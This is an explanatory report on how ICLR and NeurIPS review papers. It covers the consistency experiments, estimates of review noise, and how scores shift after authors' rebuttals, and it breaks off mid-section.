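# How rebuttals and coarse score scales shape which machine learning papers get accepted

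## How does a machine learning conference decide which papers to accept?

In peer review, other researchers judge a piece of work before a journal or conference publishes it. Most peer review in machine learning happens at conferences. Researchers submit complete papers by a fixed deadline, volunteers read and score them, and a smaller group of more senior volunteers decides which to accept. The three most influential general conferences are the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR is the youngest, with its fifteenth meeting due in 2027, and it now receives about as many papers as the older two.

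In most sciences, a conference talk is a preview and the journal article is the publication that counts. In machine learning, the conference paper usually counts more. Machine learning also has journals, which review papers on a rolling schedule, but NeurIPS (2026) now gives some journal papers a slot at the conference so that more people notice them. It has 88 such papers this year, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The usual explanation for the preference for conferences is speed. A paper submitted to ICLR on 25 September 2026 gets a decision on 16 December, less than twelve weeks later.

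In September 2026, ICLR's program chairs, who run the selection and set its rules, explained why the conference reviews papers. Their main reason was that nobody can read everything, so the field needs a procedure for picking out the findings that deserve wide attention. They also want review to push authors to make their work more solid before others read it. For people outside the field who base policy or business decisions on research they can't check themselves, acceptance serves as a mark of credibility. Universities and funders use it too when they award jobs, tenure, grants and computing time. Research institutes advertise how many papers they have accepted. For example, Mila (2026), an AI institute in Quebec, announced that its researchers had over 90 papers at this year's NeurIPS.

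The chairs say reviewers judge a paper's correctness, meaning whether the evidence supports its main claims, and its significance. They call correctness mostly objective, though checking it can take an enormous amount of work, and significance entirely subjective. So reviewers would still disagree about some papers even if they were all diligent experts who made no mistakes.

### One paper, from September to December

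ICLR 2027, for example, is still selecting papers as of 6 December 2026. According to its call for papers, authors had to register an abstract by 18 September and upload the full paper by 25 September on OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, reviews and discussion for many conferences. According to ICLR's author guidelines, the main text could run to nine pages, and the appendix could be any length, though reviewers are free to ignore it. Review is double-blind, meaning reviewers can't see who wrote a paper and authors never learn who reviewed it. The program chairs reject a paper without review, known as a desk rejection, if its text reveals the authors' identity or exceeds the page limit. ICLR 2027 also caps the number of papers one person may submit.

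Next the paper needs reviewers. Reviewers "bid" on submissions by looking through abstracts and marking which papers they would or wouldn't like to read. The conference then assigns the papers. At ICLR, area chairs can adjust the assignments, according to the conference's 2024 guide for them. An area chair is a researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. Many reviewers are also authors in the same round. At ICLR 2027, anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers, and almost every submission must have an author who reviews at least three.

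Reviewers are sometimes poorly matched to papers. When the reviews came out in November, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) collected complaints from authors in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多*. One author, Artur Chakhvadze, had received a review from someone who admitted lacking the background to judge the paper. Chakhvadze gave the reviewer credit for admitting this and blamed the assignment process.

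Reviewers then have a few weeks to write their reviews. In the previous round they had about three, and ICLR's reviewer guide asked them to summarise what the paper contributes, list its strengths and weaknesses, recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two main reasons, and put questions to the authors. Reviewers also give the paper an overall rating from a short fixed list of numbers, the score scale. Each reviewer picks this first-round score before seeing the authors' reply or the other reviews.

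ICLR released the reviews on 5 November and opened a discussion period that ran until 18 November. Authors could post a rebuttal, their written reply to the reviews, and upload a revised paper with a tenth page for new results. ICLR sets no limit on the number of comments, and any logged-in outsider may join in under their own name. After reading the rebuttal, a reviewer may raise, lower or keep the score, and some never respond.

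The other conferences limit the exchange more strictly. In 2026, ICML allowed three rounds (rebuttal, reviewer follow-up, author follow-up) of at most 5,000 characters each. NeurIPS gave authors five days in July for their rebuttals, followed by a week of discussion. ICLR has also shortened its discussion, which lasted about three weeks a year earlier.

From 19 November until decisions come out, the reviewers and the area chair discuss each paper without the authors. In the 2026 round, ICLR encouraged area chairs to hold a video meeting with the reviewers of any borderline paper, meaning one whose average score is near the acceptance line, the point where papers go from mostly rejected to mostly accepted. Reviewers then settle on their final scores, and the area chair writes a meta-review, a short judgment that weighs the reviews and the rebuttal and ends with a recommendation. Senior area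 chairs rank above the area chairs and go over the meta-reviews with them, according to ICLR's guidance for the role. The program chairs rank above everyone else.

The area chair has most of the power over which papers are accepted, although the formal chain of command is long. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, a notice about its 2026 process, told area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program".

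Authors get their ICLR 2027 decisions on 16 December. Afterwards the conference publishes the authors' names for every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones. Authors may submit a rejected paper to another conference, with or without changes, but the old version and its reviews stay online.

### What one reviewer can do to an average

Authors watch the mean of their scores most closely. ICLR 2026 reviewers chose from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Suppose four of them give a paper 4, 4, 4 and 6, for a mean of 4.5. If the rebuttal persuades one reviewer to raise a 4 to a 6, the mean becomes 5.0. In general, when one of *n* reviewers changes a score by *d* points, the mean changes by *d*/*n*, so with four reviewers the smallest possible change in the mean on that scale is half a point.

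Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*, a page on a site that tracks conference reviews, lists a mean score of 5.39 for accepted papers and 3.96 for rejected papers. One reviewer moving one step on the scale can change a paper's mean by half a point, which is about a third of that gap. The mean doesn't determine the decision on its own, though, since a paper with a mean of 2.5 was accepted that year and another with a mean of 7 was not.

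Whether a score of 5.0 gets a paper accepted depends on how other papers score. According to ICLR's fact sheet, the conference accepted 32% of submissions in 2025 and 27% in 2026. Between those two years, submissions grew by 68% and accepted papers by 45%, while the mean score of accepted papers fell from 6.43 to 5.39.

That fall has mechanical causes. ICLR had changed its score scale, and it had reset every 2026 score to its value before the rebuttals because a malicious user had exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of reviewers and authors, which led to threats and attempts at collusion. But the acceptance line fell along with the scores, as one would expect if the chairs fill a program of roughly predetermined size from the top of the ranking. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed standard that any number of papers could meet.

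So papers compete for places even if nobody enforces a formal quota. If rebuttals raised every paper's mean score by half a point, the acceptance threshold would rise by about half a point too, and almost the same papers would get in. A paper benefits when it gains more than papers with similar scores. If a reviewer never returns to read the rebuttal, the paper's chances can fall as other papers' scores rise, even though its own scores haven't dropped. Chairs can expand the program a little, so a paper that moves up doesn't always push another out.

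### ICLR 2026 in numbers

The last completed round of ICLR was by far its largest. The conference received 490 submissions in 2017 and 19,525 for 2026. The program chairs' retrospective on that round reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, and 5,355 accepted papers. ICLR breaks the outcomes down as follows:

| Outcome | Papers | Share of all submissions | Share of papers with a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
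| Accepted | 5,355 | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| Rejected after review | 8,408 | 43.1% | 61.1% |
| Withdrawn by the authors | 5,042 | 25.8% | – |
| Desk-rejected | 779 | 4.0% | – |

(The four rows add up to 59 more than the official total, a discrepancy that the retrospective leaves unexplained.)

ICLR's official acceptance rate is 27.4%, or 5,355 accepted papers out of 19,525 submissions. Only 13,763 of those submissions reached a decision, and 38.9% of them were accepted. People quote both rates, so comparing conferences or years can mislead if the denominators differ.

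Withdrawals raise the higher figure by removing weak papers from the count, without improving any paper's chances. The figure therefore doesn't give the odds of acceptance for an author who decides not to withdraw. Authors tend to withdraw after seeing bad reviews, and on Paper Copilot's figures the withdrawn papers averaged 3.36, well below even the rejected ones. If all 5,042 had stayed in and been rejected, the acceptance rate among decided papers would have been 28.5%.

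Papers that were not desk-rejected received almost exactly four reviews each on average. The retrospective describes the 76,139 reviews as the basis for the 13,763 decisions, which would come to five and a half per paper, but the total includes reviews of papers that were later withdrawn. Reviewers wrote a little over four reviews each on average. The 1,634 area chairs, twice as many as the year before, had on average eight papers to decide and several more that authors withdrew.

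ICML is in the same range, with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026 (Dudík, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). The current ICLR round looks far bigger than either. In a social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put it at 60,000 submissions and quoted another researcher as saying that ICLR 2027 had received more papers than all earlier ICLRs combined. A post is weak evidence for an exact figure, but submissions are clearly growing.

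### Why most of the evidence comes from ICLR

Studying how scores become decisions requires the scores of both accepted and rejected papers. ICLR publishes both, along with reviews, rebuttals and meta-reviews. ICLR (2025) has credited this openness with letting outsiders spot problems and run large analyses. NeurIPS also uses OpenReview, but it publishes a rejected paper's reviews only with the authors' consent, so its public sample is skewed toward accepted papers. ICML and the big computer vision conferences keep review revisions private.

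Researchers have tried to fill that gap by asking authors directly. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025), the paper behind the tracking site, describes a form that lets authors at closed conferences submit their first and final scores. In 2025, about 60% of the 1,860 authors who answered a question about it were willing to have their scores released anonymously. Authors choose whether to fill in the form, and those with a grievance or a triumph may be more likely to do so. ICLR's complete record therefore remains the better source. As a result, most of what researchers know about rebuttals, silent reviewers and score scales comes from ICLR, where discussion is unusually open, and may not fully apply to the other two conferences.

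Even ICLR's record is incomplete. OpenReview shows only the current version of each review, so when a reviewer changes a score during the discussion period, the new score replaces the old one. Someone who downloads the data after the decisions can't tell whether a 6 began as a 4. Yang and colleagues copied the scores from OpenReview repeatedly during the discussion period, which gave them a day-by-day archive for ICLR 2024 and 2025. To their knowledge, it was the only public one.

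## How often would a second committee accept the same papers?

ICLR's public record shows how one set of reviewers judged each paper, but rejected authors usually want to know whether a different set would have accepted theirs. A consistency experiment tests this directly by having two committees judge the same papers without communicating. NeurIPS ran one in 2014 and another in 2021, each on about a tenth of its submissions.

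### NeurIPS 2014

The program chairs in 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two groups by lot, divided the area chairs by hand so that each group had the expertise it needed, and had both groups review all 170 papers. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each group. The conference then accepted any paper that at least one committee wanted. Four papers dropped out along the way, and Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the decisions on the other 166:

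| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. Most of their agreement was on rejections, and two committees that each reject three quarters of the papers will agree on many rejections by chance. Agreement on accepted papers is more informative. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted (49%), and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted (50%). So about half the accepted list would have changed with a different committee. A paper rejected by one committee had a 17.5% chance of acceptance by the other.

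If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, both would accept a given paper with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and they would disagree about it with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, or 37.5%. Each would reject three quarters of what the other accepted. Lawrence's *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* compares random selection with the real outcome. At random, both committees would accept about 10 of the same papers. The real committees had 22 in common, about twice as many.

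Before the experiment, Cortes had guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence had guessed 20%, so the overall rate did not surprise them much. The field was alarmed that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. That figure is less certain than the overall rate because it rests on only the 43 or 44 papers each committee accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share of accepted papers a rerun would keep is between 38% and 64%. The area chairs also knew which papers were duplicates, though the reviewers did not.

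### NeurIPS 2021

By 2021 NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as at the time of the first experiment, and researchers commonly complained that this growth had made its reviewing noisier. The program chairs ran the experiment again that year. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a slightly different design. For each duplicated paper, the program chairs recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then randomly split them between the two copies without telling them that a second copy existed. The submitting authors learned of the duplication just before the reviews arrived and were told to answer each set independently.

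When the reviews came out, 882 duplicated papers were still in the running:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 99 |
| Only one committee accepts | 203 |
| Both committees reject | 462 |
| Authors withdraw the paper | 118 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other 195, an average acceptance rate of 22.7%. A lottery with that acceptance rate would produce disagreement on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. Of the 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) went to papers that the other committee rejected, compared with 77.3% for a lottery. Both rates are 35% lower than chance; in 2014 the disagreement rate was 31% lower than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore see no evidence that NeurIPS had become more arbitrary as it grew. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the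 other.

Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the figure of 50.6% is easy to misread because it appears in both experiments with opposite meanings. In 2021 it is the share of acceptances that the other committee overturned, and in 2014 it is the share that the other committee upheld (44 of 87). Huang also objects to counting the 118 withdrawn papers in the denominator of the 2021 disagreement rate, since they can never count as disagreement. Without them the rate is 203 of 764, or 26.6%. Removing them doesn't change the 50.6% for 2021.

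For 50 of the duplicated papers, authors replied only to the reviewers of the copy with the higher scores, and a few told the chairs that they wouldn't reply to the others. A neglected copy may do worse than it deserved, which would inflate disagreement between the committees. Only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so they can account for very few of the 203 split decisions, though authors who wrote one careful reply and one hasty reply may account for more. The duplicated papers also had a lower acceptance rate per committee (22.7%) than the papers outside the experiment (25.8%), and the chairs' best guess is that authors' uneven effort was the reason.

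### Would a stricter conference choose more reliably?

NeurIPS features a few accepted papers as "orals" (full talks) or "spotlights", and the others get a poster. The two sets of committees agreed less about the very best papers than about the rest. They picked 29 and 25 papers for an oral or spotlight, and only three papers were on both lists. An earlier summary, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues' *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, reports that the other committee had rejected more than half of each side's spotlights (13 of 25 and 13 of 23).

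Area chairs had also marked which of their decisions they would be content to see reversed. The program chairs used these marks to work out what would have happened if NeurIPS had accepted fewer or more papers. The table's last column is 100% minus the acceptance rate, because a lottery rejects an accepted paper as often as any other.

| Papers that count as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee rejects | Same figure for a lottery |
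|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except posters marked as expendable | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual decisions plus rejections marked as acceptable | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The orals and spotlights beat a lottery by only 8%, the stricter conference by 25%, and the actual conference and the more generous one by 35% each. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore advise future chairs that making NeurIPS much more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, and that making it less selective would not appreciably reduce the arbitrariness. The top row deserves some caution because it rests on about fifty selections, and because the people who choose orals also consider whether a paper will interest a broad audience, which is more a matter of taste than whether it is sound.

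### Why the committees disagreed

After the decisions, the 2021 chairs showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers what the other committee had written. They got answers about 99 papers. Respondents called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. People who answer such surveys may be more diligent, and people rarely like to reverse themselves, so the 7% probably isn't an accurate count of mistakes.

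The area chairs' markings support the idea that many of these papers could have gone either way. The disagreement rate drops from 23.0% to 16.0% if the committees count as agreeing when one rejected a paper and the other accepted it as a poster marked expendable, or when one accepted it as an ordinary poster and the other rejected it but marked it acceptable. Borderline papers don't explain all the disagreement, though, because for 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

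Sometimes one committee spotted a problem that the other missed, such as a wrong proof or very similar earlier work. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, show how easily this happens. They had a language model break 2,319 reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims and match those that made the same point. Only 34% of reviewers' claims had a counterpart in the other committee's reviews, even counting loose paraphrases. A paper's reviewers, typically seven or eight across both committees, raised 27 different issues, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. General judgments overlapped somewhat more (40%) than concrete, checkable points (31%).

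Reviewers also made mistakes. The language model judged that the paper clearly refuted 18% of the reviewers' concrete claims it checked. It read the final versions, though, and authors may have fixed some of those problems after the reviews. The sample also probably omits papers that both committees rejected, because its 298 papers match the number of duplicated papers that NeurIPS finally accepted (302 that at least one committee wanted to accept, minus four that the chairs rejected over a fatal flaw).

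Even reviewers who noticed all the same things could weigh them differently. In a survey alongside the 2021 experiment, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together and disagreed on their relative merits about a third of the time, though they knew the work as well as anyone. Cortes and Lawrence reached a similar view from the 2014 scores. They split each score into a part that all reviewers of a paper share, an offset for how generous the reviewer is in general, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper. The shared part and the remainder had almost the same variance, 1.28 and 1.27, so by that estimate about half of the variance in scores, after correcting for generosity, is personal opinion.

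### Estimating the noise without a second committee

The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the committee's workload, and ICLR has never run one. But ICLR papers have several reviews each, and the differences among them carry much of the same information. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, use a simple model to extract it. Each review is a reading of the paper's quality with some error added:

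*x* = *s* + *e*

Here *s* is the paper's quality and *e* is the error of this particular review. The model scales quality to have a variance of 1 across all papers and gives the error a variance of *v*, the review noise. If *v* is 3, the errors have three times the variance of paper quality.

Now take two reviews of one paper, *x*₁ = *s* + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *s* + *e*₂. The errors are independent, so the only thing the two readings have in common is *s*, and their covariance is the variance of *s*, which is 1. Each reading has variance 1 + *v*. A correlation is the covariance divided by the variance (when both readings have the same one), so

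correlation = 1 / (1 + *v*)

With no noise, the correlation is 1. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate *v* = 2.73 for ICLR 2023, which gives a correlation of 1/3.73 = 0.27, and *v* = 4.21 for ICLR 2027, which gives 1/5.21 = 0.19. Averaging *n* reviews reduces the error variance to *v*/*n*. With the 2023 estimate, the mean scores of two separate panels of four reviewers would correlate at 1/(1 + 2.73/4) = 0.59. With the 2027 estimate, the mean scores of two panels of three, which is closer to the number of reviews ICLR 2027 papers received, would correlate at 1/(1 + 4.21/3) = 0.42.

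Nobody observes *x* directly, because reviewers have to round it to one of the ratings on the form. The model therefore includes cut points between the ratings, and fitting it means finding the values of *v* and the cut points that make the published ratings most probable. This requires only the number of reviewers who gave each paper each rating, not their names or the text of their reviews.

The same team had already tested the model on NeurIPS in Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. In 2014 the two committees' mean scores correlated at 0.55, which implies *v* = 2.45 with three reviews per paper. In a simulated NeurIPS with that much noise, a second set of reviewers accepted 50.5% of the papers the first set had accepted. The corresponding figures for the real committees were 50% in 2014 and 49% in 2021, and the team had not fitted the model to them.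 This is decent evidence that such a crude model captures most of what happens, at least when its noise estimate comes from two independent committees.

Here are the estimates for ICLR. The final column comes from simulated conferences that accept the 32% of papers with the highest mean first-round scores, then repeat the selection with new reviewers. If the second selection were random, it would accept about 32% of the papers accepted the first time.

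| ICLR | Papers with ratings | First-round noise *v* (95% interval) | Correlation of two readings | Noise in final scores | Accepted list that a simulated rerun keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 2.73 (2.52–2.99) | 0.27 | 1.31 | 56% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.31 (3.02–3.62) | 0.23 | 1.42 | 54% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 3.58 (3.37–3.84) | 0.22 | 1.34 | 54% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.91 (3.72–4.15) | 0.20 | – | 52% |
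| 2027 | 40,458 | 4.21 (4.00–4.40) | 0.19 | – | 47% |

(The 2027 count is far below the 60,000 submissions mentioned in a social-media post, even after adding the 1,682 desk rejections and 492 early withdrawals that the same data source lists. The larger figure may include abstracts whose authors never uploaded a paper.)

First-round noise rises every year. The intervals for most neighbouring years overlap, so a single year's increase is weak evidence, but the rise from 2023 to 2027 is far outside the margins of error. Most of the drop in the last column between 2026 and 2027 comes from the four-level score scale and the smaller number of reviews per paper, rather than from the rise in noise.

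### Fewer papers stand out

ICLR data from 2023 to 2025 don't support the obvious explanation, careless reviewing by an overloaded pool. Ratings from those years are directly comparable because the conference kept the same scale and form. The variance among the reviews of one paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05 squared rating points, and reviewers' stated confidence stayed level.

The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Because *v* compares the variance among reviewers of the same paper with the variance between papers, it rose even though those reviewers disagreed no more than before. The same amount of disagreement makes papers harder to rank when they differ less from one another.

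High scores became less common. On that scale, 8 meant a clear accept, 5 meant just below the threshold, and 6 meant just above it. Ratings of 8 fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, while ratings of 5 rose from 32.3% to 35.6%. The share of papers with a mean of 6 or more dropped from 21% to 13%, though their number rose from about 1,000 to about 1,520 as the pool grew 2.4-fold. Ratings of 1 and 3 together stayed near a third of the total throughout.

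Arbuzov and colleagues offer two explanations and can't decide between them. Most of the added submissions may have been middling, so that outstanding papers became a smaller share, or reviewers may have grown reluctant to give an 8. Low ratings didn't become more common, which counts slightly against the version of the second explanation in which reviewers simply became harsher. Either way, a larger share of the papers ended up close to the acceptance line, where one reviewer's opinion can decide the outcome.

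### Why another study finds no trend

Huang's study, published a month earlier, covers 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and finds no robust trend. It reports the share of score variance due to the paper, which equals 1/(1 + *v*) in the model above. That share was 0.58 in 2017 and has stayed between 0.38 and 0.48 since. For 2023, 2024 and 2025 it was 0.434, 0.410 and 0.427, which gives *v* values of 1.30, 1.44 and 1.34. These almost exactly match Arbuzov and colleagues' figures for noise in final scores, which come from the same data.

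The difference is that Huang used final scores, the only ones in the dataset, while the rising series uses first-round scores. Noise fell from 2.73 in the first round to 1.31 at the end in 2023, and from 3.58 to 1.34 in 2025. First-round scores became worse at separating papers, but the discussion period compensated each year, largely because reviewers raised scores on papers that ended up accepted, which spread the papers out again.

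Whether final scores are the better guide depends on how much of the added agreement reflects the paper rather than the reviewers' discussion. Four reviewers who have discussed a paper will agree with each other more than with four reviewers on another committee, and a model based only on their final scores will attribute that agreement to the paper. Huang's simulations offer some evidence of this. Simulated pairs of four-person committees at NeurIPS 2021's acceptance rate disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of decided papers. With three reviewers per committee, the simulated figure was 24.0%, close enough to be compatible with the experiment. Variation in area chairs' judgment could also explain the shortfall; when Huang added random variation to the simulated decisions, the four-person figure rose to 25.7%.

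The 2014 data show a similar gap. Cortes and Lawrence's half-and-half split corresponds to a *v* of about 1, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviews. They compare this with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But for the means of three reviews the same split implies 0.75, so their reviewers agreed much more within committees than across them. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' mean scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during discussion. These results suggest that first-round scores measure agreement between independent readers better than final scores do, and that the flat series in final scores offers little reassurance.

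Huang did find one rise, in simulations with two reviewers per paper, where disagreement among decided papers grew by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two thirds of that came from withdrawals, which went from none in the 2017 data to a quarter of papers in 2025. Authors mostly withdraw papers that any committee would reject, so the remaining papers are harder to agree on. With withdrawn papers included, the rise is 0.21 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Huang's tests have only nine yearly data points, so they would miss a modest trend. Huang describes the analysis as exploratory because the plan was written after the first models were fit.

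The first-round series also has weaknesses. The five years come from different archives, collected at slightly different times, which can affect the estimates. The 2023 estimate had dropped from 2.73 to 2.22 two weeks after the first collection. The 2026 scores are the ones ICLR restored after its security incident. The 2027 data leave out papers that authors had already withdrawn, though including those that had ratings lowers the estimate only to 4.14. The changes of scale seem to have a fairly small effect. When Arbuzov and colleagues merged the older six-level ratings into four, three or two levels and refitted the model, *v* moved by at most 0.18.

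### What "quality" means here

The figures for ICLR's accepted lists come from simulations, while those for NeurIPS come from counting real decisions. The simulation accepts papers strictly by their first-round mean score and breaks ties at random. At the real conference, area chairs decide after the rebuttals and can overrule the average. The simulation also treats every reviewer and every paper as equally noisy, which is surely false. Only a consistency experiment at ICLR could show how much of the real accepted list a second committee would keep.

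In both the model and the experiments, "quality" means whatever independent reviewers have in common, including any shared prejudice, such as a liking for long tables of results. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of a conference that accepts papers according to how many references they contain, where two committees would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also see some merit in inconsistent errors, because a committee that always errs in the same direction will shut out the same kind of paper every year.

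They also compared review scores with the number of citations each 2014 paper had collected seven years later. Citations are a rough measure of influence, not of correctness. Among accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, so reviewers were somewhat better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the papers NeurIPS accepted that year.

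## How much do scores and outcomes change after authors reply to reviewers?

Most reviewers never change their first-round score, and those who do almost always raise it. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, measured this for ICLR 2024 and 2025. Paper Copilot's archive gave them about 73,000 pairs of first-round and final scores:

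| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores compared | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Unchanged | 81.3% | 75.5% |
| Raised | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| Lowered | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Papers whose mean rose | 42.0% | 50.8% |
| Papers whose mean fell | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Average score, before and after | 4.86 → 5.14 | 4.78 → 5.15 |

In 2025 reviewers raised about 17 scores for every one they lowered. Reviewers who raised a score added 1.7 points on average. The most common change was from 5 to 6, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. Moving from 5 to 6 was the smallest change the form allowed, and it turned a marginal vote against the paper into a marginal vote for it.

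Reviewers also score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and their own confidence, but they rarely update these scores. In 2025, 71% of the reviewers who changed their overall rating changed no other score. Lu (2026) warns in *From peer review nuances to best practices* that the text of the review may also stay the same, so the public record can show a harsh review next to a favourable score.

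### Leaving out withdrawn papers

About a quarter of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025 ended up withdrawn, and a reviewer has little reason to update the score of a paper that has left the competition. Arbuzov and colleagues recalculated the figures for papers that stayed in until the decision:

| ICLR | Scores unchanged | Raised | Lowered | Papers whose mean did not move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80.9% | 17% | 2% | 52% |
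| 2024 | 77.1% | 21.5% | 1.4% | 44% |
| 2025 | 68.6% | 29.9% | 1.5% | 32% |

For an author who doesn't plan to withdraw, 31% is therefore a better estimate than 25% of how many scores change. The 2024 and 2025 rows come from the same archive that Kargaran and colleagues used, so they don't independently confirm the earlier figures. The 2023 row comes from a different archive, in which Arbuzov and colleagues had to match papers across dates by the lengths of their reviews. Papers with edited reviews are harder to match and more likely to have new scores, so the 2023 row probably understates the changes, which may make the rise since then look larger than it was.

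Score changes also tend to occur on the same papers. If each score had a 31% chance of changing independently, about 78% of papers with four reviews would have at least one change. The mean score actually changed for 68%.

The series can't include ICLR 2026 because of that year's score reset. According to ICLR, the program chairs gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The chairs report that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years.

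### Scores at other conferences

Reviewers changed their scores less often at NIPS 2016, as NeurIPS was then called. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that reviewers changed the score in 1,193 (9.8%) of the 12,154 reviews submitted before the rebuttals. Authors wrote rebuttals for 2,188 papers, but scores changed on only 886, and the average change was below 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Shah and colleagues doubted that rebuttals were worth so many people's time and suggested trying a formal appeal for borderline papers instead. They also noted that reviewers may have changed their minds in their comments without changing the score, but they couldn't check because nobody had kept the original comments.

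*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) compares review scores from before and after the rebuttals at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. Reviewers raised 245 scores, lowered 248 and left 3,377 unchanged. The average was 3.17 out of 6 both before and after the rebuttals.

So score increases and decreases at ACL cancelled out, while nearly all changes at ICLR are increases. ICLR authors can keep posting comments throughout the discussion period, and some reviewers may raise their scores to make them stop. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who raised their scores "just to end back-and-forth discussion with the authors" and then stayed silent or critical when talking privately with the area chair. The chairs blamed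 fatigue and didn't report how many reviewers did this. If it is common, a raised score is weak evidence that the authors persuaded the reviewer.

Other recent figures fall between those for NIPS 2016 and ICLR 2025. *Insights from serving as one of TheWebConference 2025 Program Chairs* (2025) reports that reviewers had changed 15% of reviews by the end of the rebuttal period, the vast majority upward. Lu found that 29.7% of 3,006 reviews at EMNLP 2025, another language-processing conference, had a new overall score after the rebuttal. Most of these changes were half a point, and about two thirds of the half-point changes crossed a boundary between recommendations (2.5 to 3, or 3 to 3.5, in either direction). Lu's study compares submissions with their published versions, so its sample probably consists mostly of accepted papers, and the share of changed scores may be lower among all submissions.

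### How much the ranking changes

The average ICLR 2025 paper gained 0.37 points, and the score needed for acceptance rises as scores do. If one of four reviewers moves from 5 to 6 after reading a rebuttal, the paper's mean rises by only 0.25, so it loses ground to the average competitor.

In the archive, the share of papers whose mean score rose went from 42% in 2024 to 51% in 2025, while the share of papers accepted barely changed, from 31.2% to 32.1%. Of the papers whose mean score stayed the same, ICLR accepted 12.4% in 2024 and 7.8% in 2025. A rise in withdrawals explains some of that drop, but we would also expect a drop when more competing papers' scores rise.

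Kargaran and colleagues ranked papers by their mean score in the first round and again by their final mean score. Nearly 20% of the papers first ranked in the top 30%, which is close to ICLR's acceptance rate, dropped out of that group in the final ranking. More than 40% dropped out of the top 5%, and only about 10% dropped out of the top half.

They suggest that authors whose papers look safe have little reason to push for higher scores, while authors slightly below them do. Turnover is also higher on shorter lists because a larger share of their papers sit close to the cutoff, where one reviewer's change of mind is enough to push them off. Most papers that drop out of the top 5% still get accepted, so turnover there mainly affects who gives a talk, while turnover near the 30% mark can decide which papers are accepted.

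Arbuzov and colleagues repeated the exercise without withdrawn papers and found more movement. Ranking papers by final instead of initial scores replaced 23% of the top 32% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. A few papers would have swapped places even if no score had changed, because many tie at the cutoff and the calculation breaks ties at random each time. Their simulated rerun of ICLR 2025 with new reviewers replaced 46% of the accepted papers. So whether a paper is accepted seems to depend more on which reviewers it gets than on what happens after they post their scores.

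### Why acceptance rates don't measure the effect of a rebuttal

At ICLR 2025, 55.7% of papers whose mean score rose were accepted, compared with 7.8% of papers whose mean score stayed the same. Kargaran and colleagues warn that their results are correlations, and there are several reasons to doubt that a successful rebuttal makes acceptance seven times as likely.

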